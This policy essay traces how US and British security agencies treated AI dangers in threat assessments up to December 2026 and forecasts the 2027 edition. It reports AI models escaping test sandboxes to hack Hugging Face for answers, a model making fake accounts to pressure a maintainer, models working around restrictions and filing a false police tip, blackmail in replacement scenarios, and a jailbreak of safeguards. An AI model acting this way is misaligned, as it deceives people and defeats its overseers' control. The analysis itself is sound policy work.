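The assessment added a new heading but left out several dangers of AI. ODNI praised generative AI's "realistic video and audio" without mentioning that people use it to deceive. The section on cyber threats describes ransomware groups attacking faster and in greater volume, and North Korean workers using false credentials to get jobs at American companies, but it does not mention AI. The section on weapons of mass destruction still lists genome editing, ten years after Clapper added it, along with synthetic biology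 and nanotechnology. It does not mention AI either, even though chemical weapons had been one of ODNI's examples two years earlier.

Different analysts draft different sections, so poor coordination may explain some of this. It doesn't explain the absence of AI disinformation very well, because that subject had appeared under both China and Russia the year before and the administration was known to dislike the subject.

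### Machines that "autonomously violate"

Gabbard's prepared statement for the 18 March hearing (ODNI, 2026) went further than the written assessment in two places. She predicted that AI would "likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", helping both attackers and defenders work faster. She gave the example of hackers who used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions.

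Defense One called that operation "China-run", but the prepared text doesn't name a country. Her description matches a case that the AI company Anthropic had made public that August, in which a criminal used its Claude model to break into at least 17 organizations, choose which files to steal and write the ransom demands. Anthropic disclosed a Chinese campaign in November, and the two are easy to confuse. The difference matters to whether AI is mainly a tool of rival states, because in the August case it let someone with no state behind them do work that would once have needed a team.

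Gabbard's statement also added that it was critical for humans to stay in charge of AI and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests" of Americans. The written assessment says people have to keep control of machines but doesn't say what would happen if they didn't. The statement identifies the machine itself as the source of the threat and says the danger extends "across all domains". No earlier director is known to have given Congress a similar warning at an annual threats hearing.

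It is hard to know how much to infer from this sentence. "Autonomously" could refer to a drone picking the wrong target, and Defense One did read the written remark about autonomy as a warning about warfare. It could also refer to loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and cannot readily be stopped or corrected. Gabbard's wording fits the second meaning better, because a malfunctioning weapon would not usually be described as violating the interests of a whole people. But neither text gives an example or mentions a test, an incident or a type of system.

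Neither text gives a probability. A directive for American analysts assigns rough percentages to the words they use, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Gabbard's prediction about cyber threats uses that word, so later events can confirm or refute it. The phrase "may threaten" is too vague to test this way. The written sentence tells readers what is essential and forecasts nothing, which makes it closer to the policy advice that analysts are trained to leave out.

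Gabbard's statement on cyberattacks was better supported than the written text, which suggests that the people who prepared her statement knew things the drafters of the cyber section had left out. She may still have overstated what the agencies had written, as witnesses at earlier hearings had tended to do, including Admiral Wilson on Cuban hackers.

### What Congress got when it asked a different question

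The Department of Homeland Security publishes an annual assessment of threats inside the United States. In the September 2023 edition, it warned that foreign governments were using AI to make their disinformation more believable, and that hackers were using it to attack more victims with less effort. In the spring of 2024, the department completed a separate report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which President Biden had ordered the previous October. The department concluded that AI could lower the barriers for people of every skill level who wanted to plan such an attack. Both papers are more specific than what the intelligence community wrote about AI and weapons in its annual assessment. All of these documents describe the danger as people using AI to do harm.

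Congress asked for a broader assessment in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense bill. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had proposed the act. It required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess dangers that could seriously set back or end human civilization within the next thirty years. Congress listed nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies.

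The department gave the work to RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government. Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) published the result that October as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, with AI as the sixth danger. They judged that the overall risk of catastrophe had been growing in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They wrote that AI could make several of the other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or speeding up a nuclear crisis. It could also destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and might leave people no longer in charge of their own affairs.

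A report written for the US government, at the order of Congress, had discussed humans losing their power to AI seventeen months before Gabbard testified. It could do so mostly because Congress had asked a broader question. ODNI looks mainly one year ahead and at threats to one country, while Congress had asked about threats to the whole of civilization over thirty years, and had not required that they come from an enemy. The estimates for AI were necessarily weaker than those for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate asteroids' orbits and study the craters left by past impacts, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out a rate.

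The RAND assessment had little visible effect on the intelligence community's own assessment. ODNI published its 2025 edition five months later and did not discuss AI as a danger in itself. The act behind the RAND assessment requires a new one only every ten years, which is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

In May 2025, a smaller RAND team of Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon returned to the worst case, human extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. The team found extinction extremely hard to bring about by any of these means but could not rule it out. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, gain access to physical systems, deceive people for long enough, and keep operating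 without human maintenance. Governments already recognized all three dangers, which supports the view that AI worsens known threats. However, the team chose which dangers to study, and a less familiar one would be hard to analyze.

### Britain lists AI but does not score it

The Cabinet Office included AI in the National Risk Register of August 2023 as a "chronic risk", its term for a long-running problem that wears down the economy, society or national security. Climate change and antibiotic resistance were in the same group. The short passage on AI covered opportunities and government plans at about the same length as harm. The main plan was the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park that November.

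Because officials classed AI as a chronic risk, they did not put it on the register's grid, where they score specific events, so it could not rank high on impact alone. Loss of control over an AI system might well do so, but someone would first have to write a reasonable worst case, and COVID-19 had shown how badly a single written scenario can mislead. In July 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 of them. It includes AI, again without a score on the grid.

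British intelligence assessments were more definite. A week before the Bletchley summit, the government published a paper on the security risks of generative AI up to 2025, based partly on classified work. The paper judged that generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some risks. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. No US director of national intelligence made a comparable public judgment until Gabbard's statement, and the written assessment did not include it.

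Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, discussed the risk of losing control of AI in his annual speech on 16 October 2025. Most of the speech dealt with terrorists and hostile states, which he said were already using AI for propaganda and reconnaissance or to improve cyberattacks. He then turned to possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood plot and was on the whole optimistic about technology. AI might never "mean" harm, he said, but it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

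For AI, McCallum set aside Deutch's rule that a threat requires intent, a large step for the head of an agency that investigates people. He also identified the danger more clearly than Gabbard did five months later, because evading oversight is something a machine might do and officials could look for. He said MI5, GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, should be thinking about it. But his remarks were a passage in a speech and did not change the risk register, and he published no estimate of how likely the danger was.

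### A magnifier of old threats?

The journalist Ken Klippenstein, who covers the American security agencies, argues in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (September 2026) that the agencies are right to treat AI as magnifying existing threats.

A good deal of the record up to March 2026 supports his view. A criminal used AI to extort hospitals, propagandists used it to invent news anchors, and armies used it to pick targets. In each case there was a person to identify and perhaps arrest, and an office that already watched that kind of person. An agency that moved AI from its cyber, terrorism and weapons analysts to a separate team might understand all of these subjects less well. Richard Betts's warning about agencies that always report the worst case applies here too.

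Klippenstein defends the view that AI mainly magnifies other threats, but the written assessment of 2026 is a poor example of it. On that view, AI belongs in the sections on the threats it magnifies. ODNI instead gave AI its own section, mentioned it briefly in the pages on warfare and China, and left it out of those on cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The 2025 edition, the British papers and Gabbard's remarks on extortion fit the view much better. A drawback of treating AI as a magnifier is that, as with climate change, a director can remove it from the assessment and keep the threats, which is what ODNI did with AI disinformation.

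Those who think the assessments lag the evidence have two complaints of unequal strength. The first concerns known adversaries' use of AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty companies and government agencies. It said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for them to check its account. Even so, a new kind of Chinese operation had been reported four months before ODNI's cutoff date, and China is the first country the cyber section discusses. ODNI's assessment left the operation out, which is a failure even by the magnifier reading's standard.

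The second complaint is that the agencies had evidence of AI acting against its operators and did not use it. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on 16 models from several companies, in which each model worked for an invented firm and received information that it was about to be replaced. Many tried to blackmail the executive responsible over an affair. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 was written by experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a panel nominated by 30 countries. Its section on loss of control reported that some experts found the danger implausible and others thought it likely.

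Intelligence analysts in early 2026 had reason to be careful with this material, because the researchers had built a scenario that left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and nobody had been harmed. But analysts routinely deal with disagreement among experts and have a standard way of reporting it. They could have written that loss of control was unlikely in the coming year and that they had low confidence in this judgment. Congress would have learned more from that sentence than from the one about what is essential, and the incidents that followed in 2026 would have tested the judgment.

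The law may partly explain this silence. The CIA and most of the other agencies exist to watch foreigners, while the most capable AI systems in early 2026 belonged to American companies. Senate staff had found a similar gap for computer attacks in 1996. A danger that begins in a San Francisco laboratory fits the agencies' role even less well, because it may involve no foreigner. China's AI program does fall within their role, and they wrote about it every year.

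### How far the sentences on control go

The American assessment has given AI its own section since March 2026, or since 2016 if a headed paragraph counts. Loss of control gets only two sentences under that heading, which is a passing mention on the levels of recognition. No National Intelligence Estimate on loss of control is public, and the assessment's list of top concerns for the homeland, which runs from organized crime to weapons of mass destruction, does not include AI in any form. The intelligence agencies did not write the RAND report and have not adopted its conclusions, so it does not count as a dedicated estimate.

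Britain is further along in that its AI Security Institute has had a budget and staff to study such risks since 2023, but the institute is a research body in a civilian ministry and cannot order companies to do anything. The government created it before the risk register had a scored entry for AI, much as the United States had a drug agency long before drugs rose in its threat assessment.

Even a passing mention has some value because officials who want to work on the problem can cite the director, but it can easily disappear from later assessments. Coats's sentence about AI systems surprising the people who rely on them did not become a regular feature after 2019, and ODNI dropped its 2024 mention of unintended consequences the following year.

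## How did security agencies react to what AI models did in 2026?

Between April and December 2026, security agencies in the United States and allied countries responded to the danger of AI being used for hacking within weeks of seeing what new models could do. They left the danger of models acting without authorization almost entirely to the companies that build them and to a British testing institute. The agencies rarely used formal threat assessments, relying instead on private briefings, public advisories and, in one case, trade law.

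### A model too good at hacking to release

In April Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to make generally available. The program, Project Glasswing, let firms such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia look for flaws in their own products before attackers had similar tools. By 23 April Anthropic had briefed officials from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. A commentary in Fortune (2026), which reported the briefings, called Mythos a "wake-up call" and AI a "threat multiplier", like climate change.

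Anthropic had an incentive to warn that a model was dangerously capable, because the warning also advertised the model. Banks had the opposite incentive in the 1990s, when they kept quiet about computer attacks for fear of losing customers. Anthropic's warning could still be true, but officials had good reason to run their own tests. US intelligence agencies tested Mythos through Glasswing, using it to look for flaws in sensitive government systems.

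### The June executive order

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The May draft would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days before other outsiders got it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

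Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA director decides, after classified testing, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then offer the government early access and work with it to choose which other partners see the model first, but they don't have to. Trump expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. He also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

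This gave an intelligence agency a standing job on AI, but no new money, less than three months after an annual assessment that had only one clause on AI and hacking. CISA, which received much of the other work, had lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

The classified tests cover only what a model can do to computers. The order does not require anyone to check whether a model will stay within its instructions. It also gives no task to the Director of National Intelligence, although it names officials as far from the subject as the head of the personnel office. This may be because the NSA is the obvious place to test hacking skills, but the director's office was also in turmoil. On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate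 Intelligence Committee, was attacking the choice of Bill Pulte, the government's housing finance regulator, as acting director. Warner's office said the appointment threatened the independence of the intelligence community.

### What Warner repeated

On 11 June, at a public hearing of the Banking Committee, on which he also sits, Warner said that an AI tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him this. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research organizations. None of them could confirm or correct what Rudd had said.

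Warner wanted Congress to require testing. He said "thank God it was Anthropic" that had built the tool, and that the country could not count on the next company being as careful, according to *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* on the blog Virtual Uncle. After *The Economist* quoted his line about classified systems, social media users presented it as confirmation by the NSA of a breach.

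*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours during a test, which did not mean that it had exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to take the quotation in it literally and regretted printing it without caveats. Joshi later added that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd, who did speak of hours rather than weeks but was referring to a test of internal networks by the government's own people.

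Security experts quoted in IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) also objected that classified networks are cut off from the outside, so an attacker has to get in before the ability to find flaws is useful. They added that Mythos still needed an expert to guide it to the critical flaws.

Even with these caveats, an intelligence agency test found that an AI model could locate weaknesses in some of the country's most sensitive systems within hours. That is important, though less sensational than Warner's version. Military networks were already vulnerable in 1997, when NSA testers got into them within days using free software, so the speed is the newer development. It is still secret how many systems the test involved and how much of the work the human testers did.

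### Eighteen days of export control

Anthropic released Fable 5, a restricted version of its newer Mythos 5 model, to the public on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of the summer by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. The NSA lost its access to Mythos, as IANS Research noted, and so did Britain's AI Security Institute.

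Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Amazon took these findings to senior officials. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that older Claude models and free Chinese ones could too. More than 100 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

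The legal basis was as disputed as the technical one. American export law mostly covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote use, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. The department's letter relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the ban to all foreigners, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

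Officials then eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June they let selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June they lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to future models before release, report misuse and share what it learned about ways around its safeguards. It also installed a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The department kept the right to reimpose the ban but published no criteria for doing so. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the approach as volatile.

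Some observers saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had already quarreled with the administration over military uses of its models, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw a pattern of officials increasing the pressure each time the company refused a request. It also noted that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Those reviews don't prove that the order was punitive, because a reviewer can miss a trick that somebody else finds a few days later. The settlement's terms fit both explanations, since the filter dealt with Amazon's discovery but the promise of early access went well beyond it.

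The government treated OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly but less harshly. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted users, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Less than four weeks after Trump disclaimed any licensing system, his officials had decided who could use the newest models of two companies.

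### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

On 22 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning to business leaders. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely. The agency heads wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defense, and they put the timeline at months rather than years.

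The agency heads did not say what would happen within those months. CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (2026) took them to mean that models capable of overwhelming governments' defenses were on the way. CyberScoop took them to mean that everyone would gain access to abilities like those of the restricted models. The second was a much safer forecast, because free models were about six to eight months behind the best commercial ones. The agency heads also gave no probability, so it would be hard to prove them wrong.

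The agencies advised installing security updates faster, replacing old systems, limiting access to important ones and rehearsing for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new, but such measures are worth taking even without a more specific warning. Olivia Shen, a technology and security specialist at the University of Sydney, told CNN that small and medium-sized firms would be "sitting ducks" without them.

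The agency heads cited no secret evidence, and they probably depended a good deal on AI companies. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre said in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it was using frontier models itself and working with the firms that provide them.

The joint warning describes AI as a tool for "malicious actors" and for those who defend against them. It never mentions that AI might misbehave without a malicious actor. The warning does not name a foreign enemy, but American politicians soon named one. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored that China was months, perhaps weeks, from matching American AI.

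### Chinese copies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company sends a leading model a vast number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the replies, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The agencies complained that Chinese firms were doing this to American companies' models without permission. Engineers routinely and legitimately distill their own models.

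AI companies had already been complaining about rivals copying their models by questioning them. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025, about twenty months before the advisory. The companies would have had much of the evidence, because the questions arrive at their servers. They also had a commercial interest, since a rival that copies a model can sell something similar for less. But a copy can also be a security problem, because it may lack the original's safeguards.

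### When nobody told the model to do it

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in to get the answers. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and began to contain it before knowing who was responsible.

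Similar reports followed. On 29 July the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during a hacking exercise in which they had been told they had no internet access. The exercise's invented target happened to share its name with a real website.

In October the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment, described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had left the model's internet access on and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so the model differed somewhat from the version available to ordinary users. When researchers replayed the scenario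 and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they believed they weren't.

Anthropic reported a different group of cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable",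 according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

Of the intelligence agencies, the FBI is the most likely to have taken up these incidents. According to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the models started trying to escape on 9 July and OpenAI "supposedly" did not realize what had happened until the FBI called on 18 or 19 July. If that is right, a security agency knew about the most serious incident of the year before the company that caused it did. But the FBI would have been doing ordinary police work, looking for whoever had broken into a company, and it published no warning about models that escape from tests.

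No other American or British intelligence agency is publicly known to have issued an advisory or assessment on the subject. The NSA's public news items on frontier models are the Five Eyes warning, which covers attackers who use AI, and the September advisory, which covers Chinese companies. The UK AI Security Institute did the most thorough government work on the incidents, but it belongs to the science ministry. Ken McCallum had urged study of the danger a year earlier, and MI5 and GCHQ may well have done this in secret.

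The agencies could defend leaving this to others. Nobody had suffered serious harm, and the institute and the companies understood the models far better than an intelligence officer would. The incidents had no foreign culprit, and often no culprit. In his June order Trump told prosecutors to give priority to cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law covers intentional acts, and the people running OpenAI's test had not meant to break into anything. Trade controls and counterintelligence are similarly designed for cases where someone wants the model for a hostile purpose.

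Security agencies might be expected to notice that a danger they had listed in March had begun to occur. Tulsi Gabbard had told the Senate that machines might "autonomously violate the interests" of Americans, and the victim, Hugging Face, is an American company. It could not tell at first who the intruder was, as also happened in Solar Sunrise in 1998. Investigators now have to consider that an intruder may be a model taking a test.

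### A prime minister asks for human control

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave the plainest official warning that year about loss of control. On 30 November he called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by his office, he warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which governments would support human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He also planned to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

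Burnham's call went further than McCallum's speech because he proposed government action, though he did not yet propose to compel anyone. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. His call also did not give loss of control a scored entry in the risk register. A head of government can put a danger on the agenda without waiting for analysts, as Clinton did with the environment in 1996, but whether it stays there may depend on how long he remains in office.

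### The weak codes

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day break some of the older codes that protect messages, payments and software updates. Governments had been planning the move for years, so the sudden urgency was strange. After a briefing from the Americans, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that someone had discovered a new and valid weakness in methods now in use, but it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

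On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had told the US government before anyone else. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public was in no immediate danger and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards. They also brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance, but the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

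This arrangement has a precedent. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack codes and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published the same technique about fifteen years later, around 1990. The reason for secrecy is stronger this time, because organizations need time to replace the weak methods and a published attack would help criminals first. But outsiders cannot judge how urgent the replacement is, and other companies may find the same weaknesses with their own models and not disclose them.

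This was the year's fastest official response to something an AI model had found. It also required the least change from the agencies, because protecting codes is one of the NSA's oldest jobs and the remedy already existed.

### Who knew, and what they kept to themselves

Private companies had most of the important evidence in 2026, and the government added some secrets of its own.

| Discovery | Who knew first | How the public heard | What stayed secret |
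|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos could find flaws quickly | Anthropic | The company, then a senator | Results of the government's tests |
| Fable 5's safeguards could fail | Amazon | Anthropic's notice of the ban | The standard for banning a model |
| OpenAI's models had broken into a company | Hugging Face, without knowing the culprit | OpenAI | What the FBI knew, if it called |
| Some encryption was weak | Anthropic and OpenAI | NSA guidance, then the companies | Which algorithms, and how to attack them |

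AI companies were more forthcoming than the hacked firms of the 1990s, at least about their models' capabilities. They were slower to disclose what the models had done, as the Philadelphia police complained, and the agencies had no general right to that information. Spencer Fane noted that on 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed a draft bill that would have made reporting mandatory for large AI developers and blocked state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

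The government also kept its own rules secret. Trump's order set a deadline of 1 August for the classified tests and the voluntary framework, but the deadline passed without a public announcement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 3 August, Warner, Adam Schiff and three other Democratic senators wrote to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, among others, and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. They cited the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that the government "cannot be passive". According to Spencer Fane's list of their questions, the senators asked when officials may restrict a model and how a company can appeal, but did not ask about models that act on their own. In early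 November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

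## What does this history predict for the recognition of AI dangers?

The next annual threat assessment is due on 1 February 2027 and will be the first test of how well the earlier cases apply to AI. In those cases, a danger gained recognition more easily if it had a senior official's backing, fit a familiar category and involved a foreign enemy. A dispute between the parties made recognition harder. AI-enabled hacking meets nearly all the conditions for a high place in the assessment, while loss of control meets very few.

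Jay Clayton, who did get his Senate hearing in July, is now director of national intelligence and responsible for the 2027 edition. In October, President Trump also chose him for an unusual second job, leading a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, which Clayton chairs, is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

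Mike McConnell had the same office and access when he put computer attacks back on the list in 2008. But McConnell was warning about attacks by others, while Clayton would be describing a danger he is supposed to have under control, which gives him a reason to sound reassuring. The 2027 edition will therefore probably contain more about AI, but its warnings will not necessarily be stronger.

### Hacking: the safest prediction

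AI-enabled hacking follows the path of computer attacks because it is the same danger with a better tool. It involves foreign adversaries, the NSA already has the job of dealing with it, and a government test found flaws in sensitive American systems within hours. Politicians of both parties worry about it. The cyber section of the March 2026 assessment still left AI out, but a second omission would be very strange after the warnings the NSA issued that year. There is about a 95 percent chance that the 2027 cyber section will discuss AI, and this prediction is wrong if it doesn't. By 2028, AI will probably be one of the first things in that section.

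Encryption is a harder case. In March 2026 ODNI discussed broken encryption only as something that would result from a quantum computer nobody had yet built. Nine months later two AI companies reported weaknesses in encryption methods already in use. Drafters ought to revise that passage, but they may prefer to say nothing while organizations replace the weak methods. Dennis Blair likewise left the flash drive incident out of the cyber pages of his 2010 assessment.

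### Biological weapons: an easy addition

AI help with biological weapons looks most like genome editing, which James Clapper added to the weapons section in 2016 without waiting for anyone to misuse it. The 2026 weapons section already lists technologies that ODNI thought could lead to new biological threats, including bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data) and synthetic biology, so ODNI could add AI with one word. The same sentence covers accidental releases of pathogens, so a danger can be included in that section without involving an enemy.

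However, nobody is publicly known to have made a biological weapon with AI's help, and ODNI dropped its 2024 remark about AI and chemical weapons after one edition. The chance of a mention is perhaps 60 percent in 2027 and 85 percent by 2029. A separate heading is unlikely before an attack or a near miss. The comparison with genome editing would look weaker if there were no mention through 2029, or if a separate heading appeared without an attack or a near miss.

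Mentioning AI dangers in a threat assessment might not lead to much action. Genome editing has been in the assessment for most of a decade with no obvious effect, and the government did not fill its stockpile of masks despite years of pandemic warnings.

### Military rivalry: already there

The agencies have written about China's AI program for years, so the only open question is how much space it will get. When the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its annual intelligence bill in July, its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The closest precedent is missiles, the kind of threat the series was designed to describe. Although ODNI says it looks mainly one year ahead, it projected in 2026 that the number of missiles threatening the homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Analysts are comfortable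 projecting the size of a rival's arsenal years ahead, and they will probably do the same for chips and models.

They are less likely to warn that the rivalry could cause an accident. Dan Coats raised that possibility in 2019, but his successors dropped it. Some senators are more interested. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill under which the intelligence agencies' research arm would study how the agencies' own use of AI could lead to unintended escalation. The findings almost certainly won't be ready in time for the 2027 assessment. There is about a 25 percent chance that the assessment discusses such an accident. If it gives accidents as much space as the race for leadership, the missile comparison is a poor one.

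### Loss of control: a sentence, probably not a section

Like climate change, loss of control over AI involves no enemy, and it resembles the year-2000 problem because it is a fault in machines that people built. George Tenet gave the year-2000 problem more words than information warfare in 1999, so a technical fault can get attention even when no enemy is behind it. But engineers could demonstrate that fault by setting a clock forward, and everyone knew when it would occur. The incidents of 2026 demonstrated that models sometimes act without authorization, but they did not establish when a loss of control might occur, and researchers still disagree about how far the behavior could go.

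The other conditions are mostly missing too. No American intelligence agency is publicly responsible for tracking the problem. The harm so far has been small and has fallen mainly on private companies. A series of small incidents did move the Pentagon to act in 1998, but those were intrusions into its own computers.

The 2027 edition will probably repeat a general statement that humans must stay in control of AI (about 80 percent). It is much less likely to describe one of the 2026 incidents (25 percent) or to state how likely a serious loss of control is (10 percent). The first longer passage may well be about an adversary, for example a warning that a hastily built Chinese model could escape its makers. Analysts similarly got climate change into the assessment by attaching it to threats they already followed.

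If AI causes no serious harm first, loss of control has perhaps a one-in-five chance of getting its own heading in the threat assessment by 2030. After a serious accident that the public heard about at once, it would probably get one in the next edition, much as disease gained prominence in 2021. A heading or a stated probability in 2027 would show that a danger with no adversary behind it can gain prominence before it causes a disaster. If ODNI drops the subject, even the one-in-five estimate was too high.

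Britain could move sooner. Its risk register can include dangers that don't come from an enemy, and Andy Burnham has already asked for international rules on human control. Britain could add a scored entry for loss of control over AI to the register before the end of 2028, though this is somewhat less likely than not.

### AI that does AI research

The automation of AI research has no good match among the earlier cases. AI systems would take over designing, testing and improving their successors, which would speed up progress. This harms nobody by itself, but it would leave less time to deal with every other danger. The nearest precedent is perhaps Willis Ware's 1970 report, in which a few specialists described a weakness long before anyone had much reason to exploit it. Threat assessments did not give computer attacks a heading until 26 years later.

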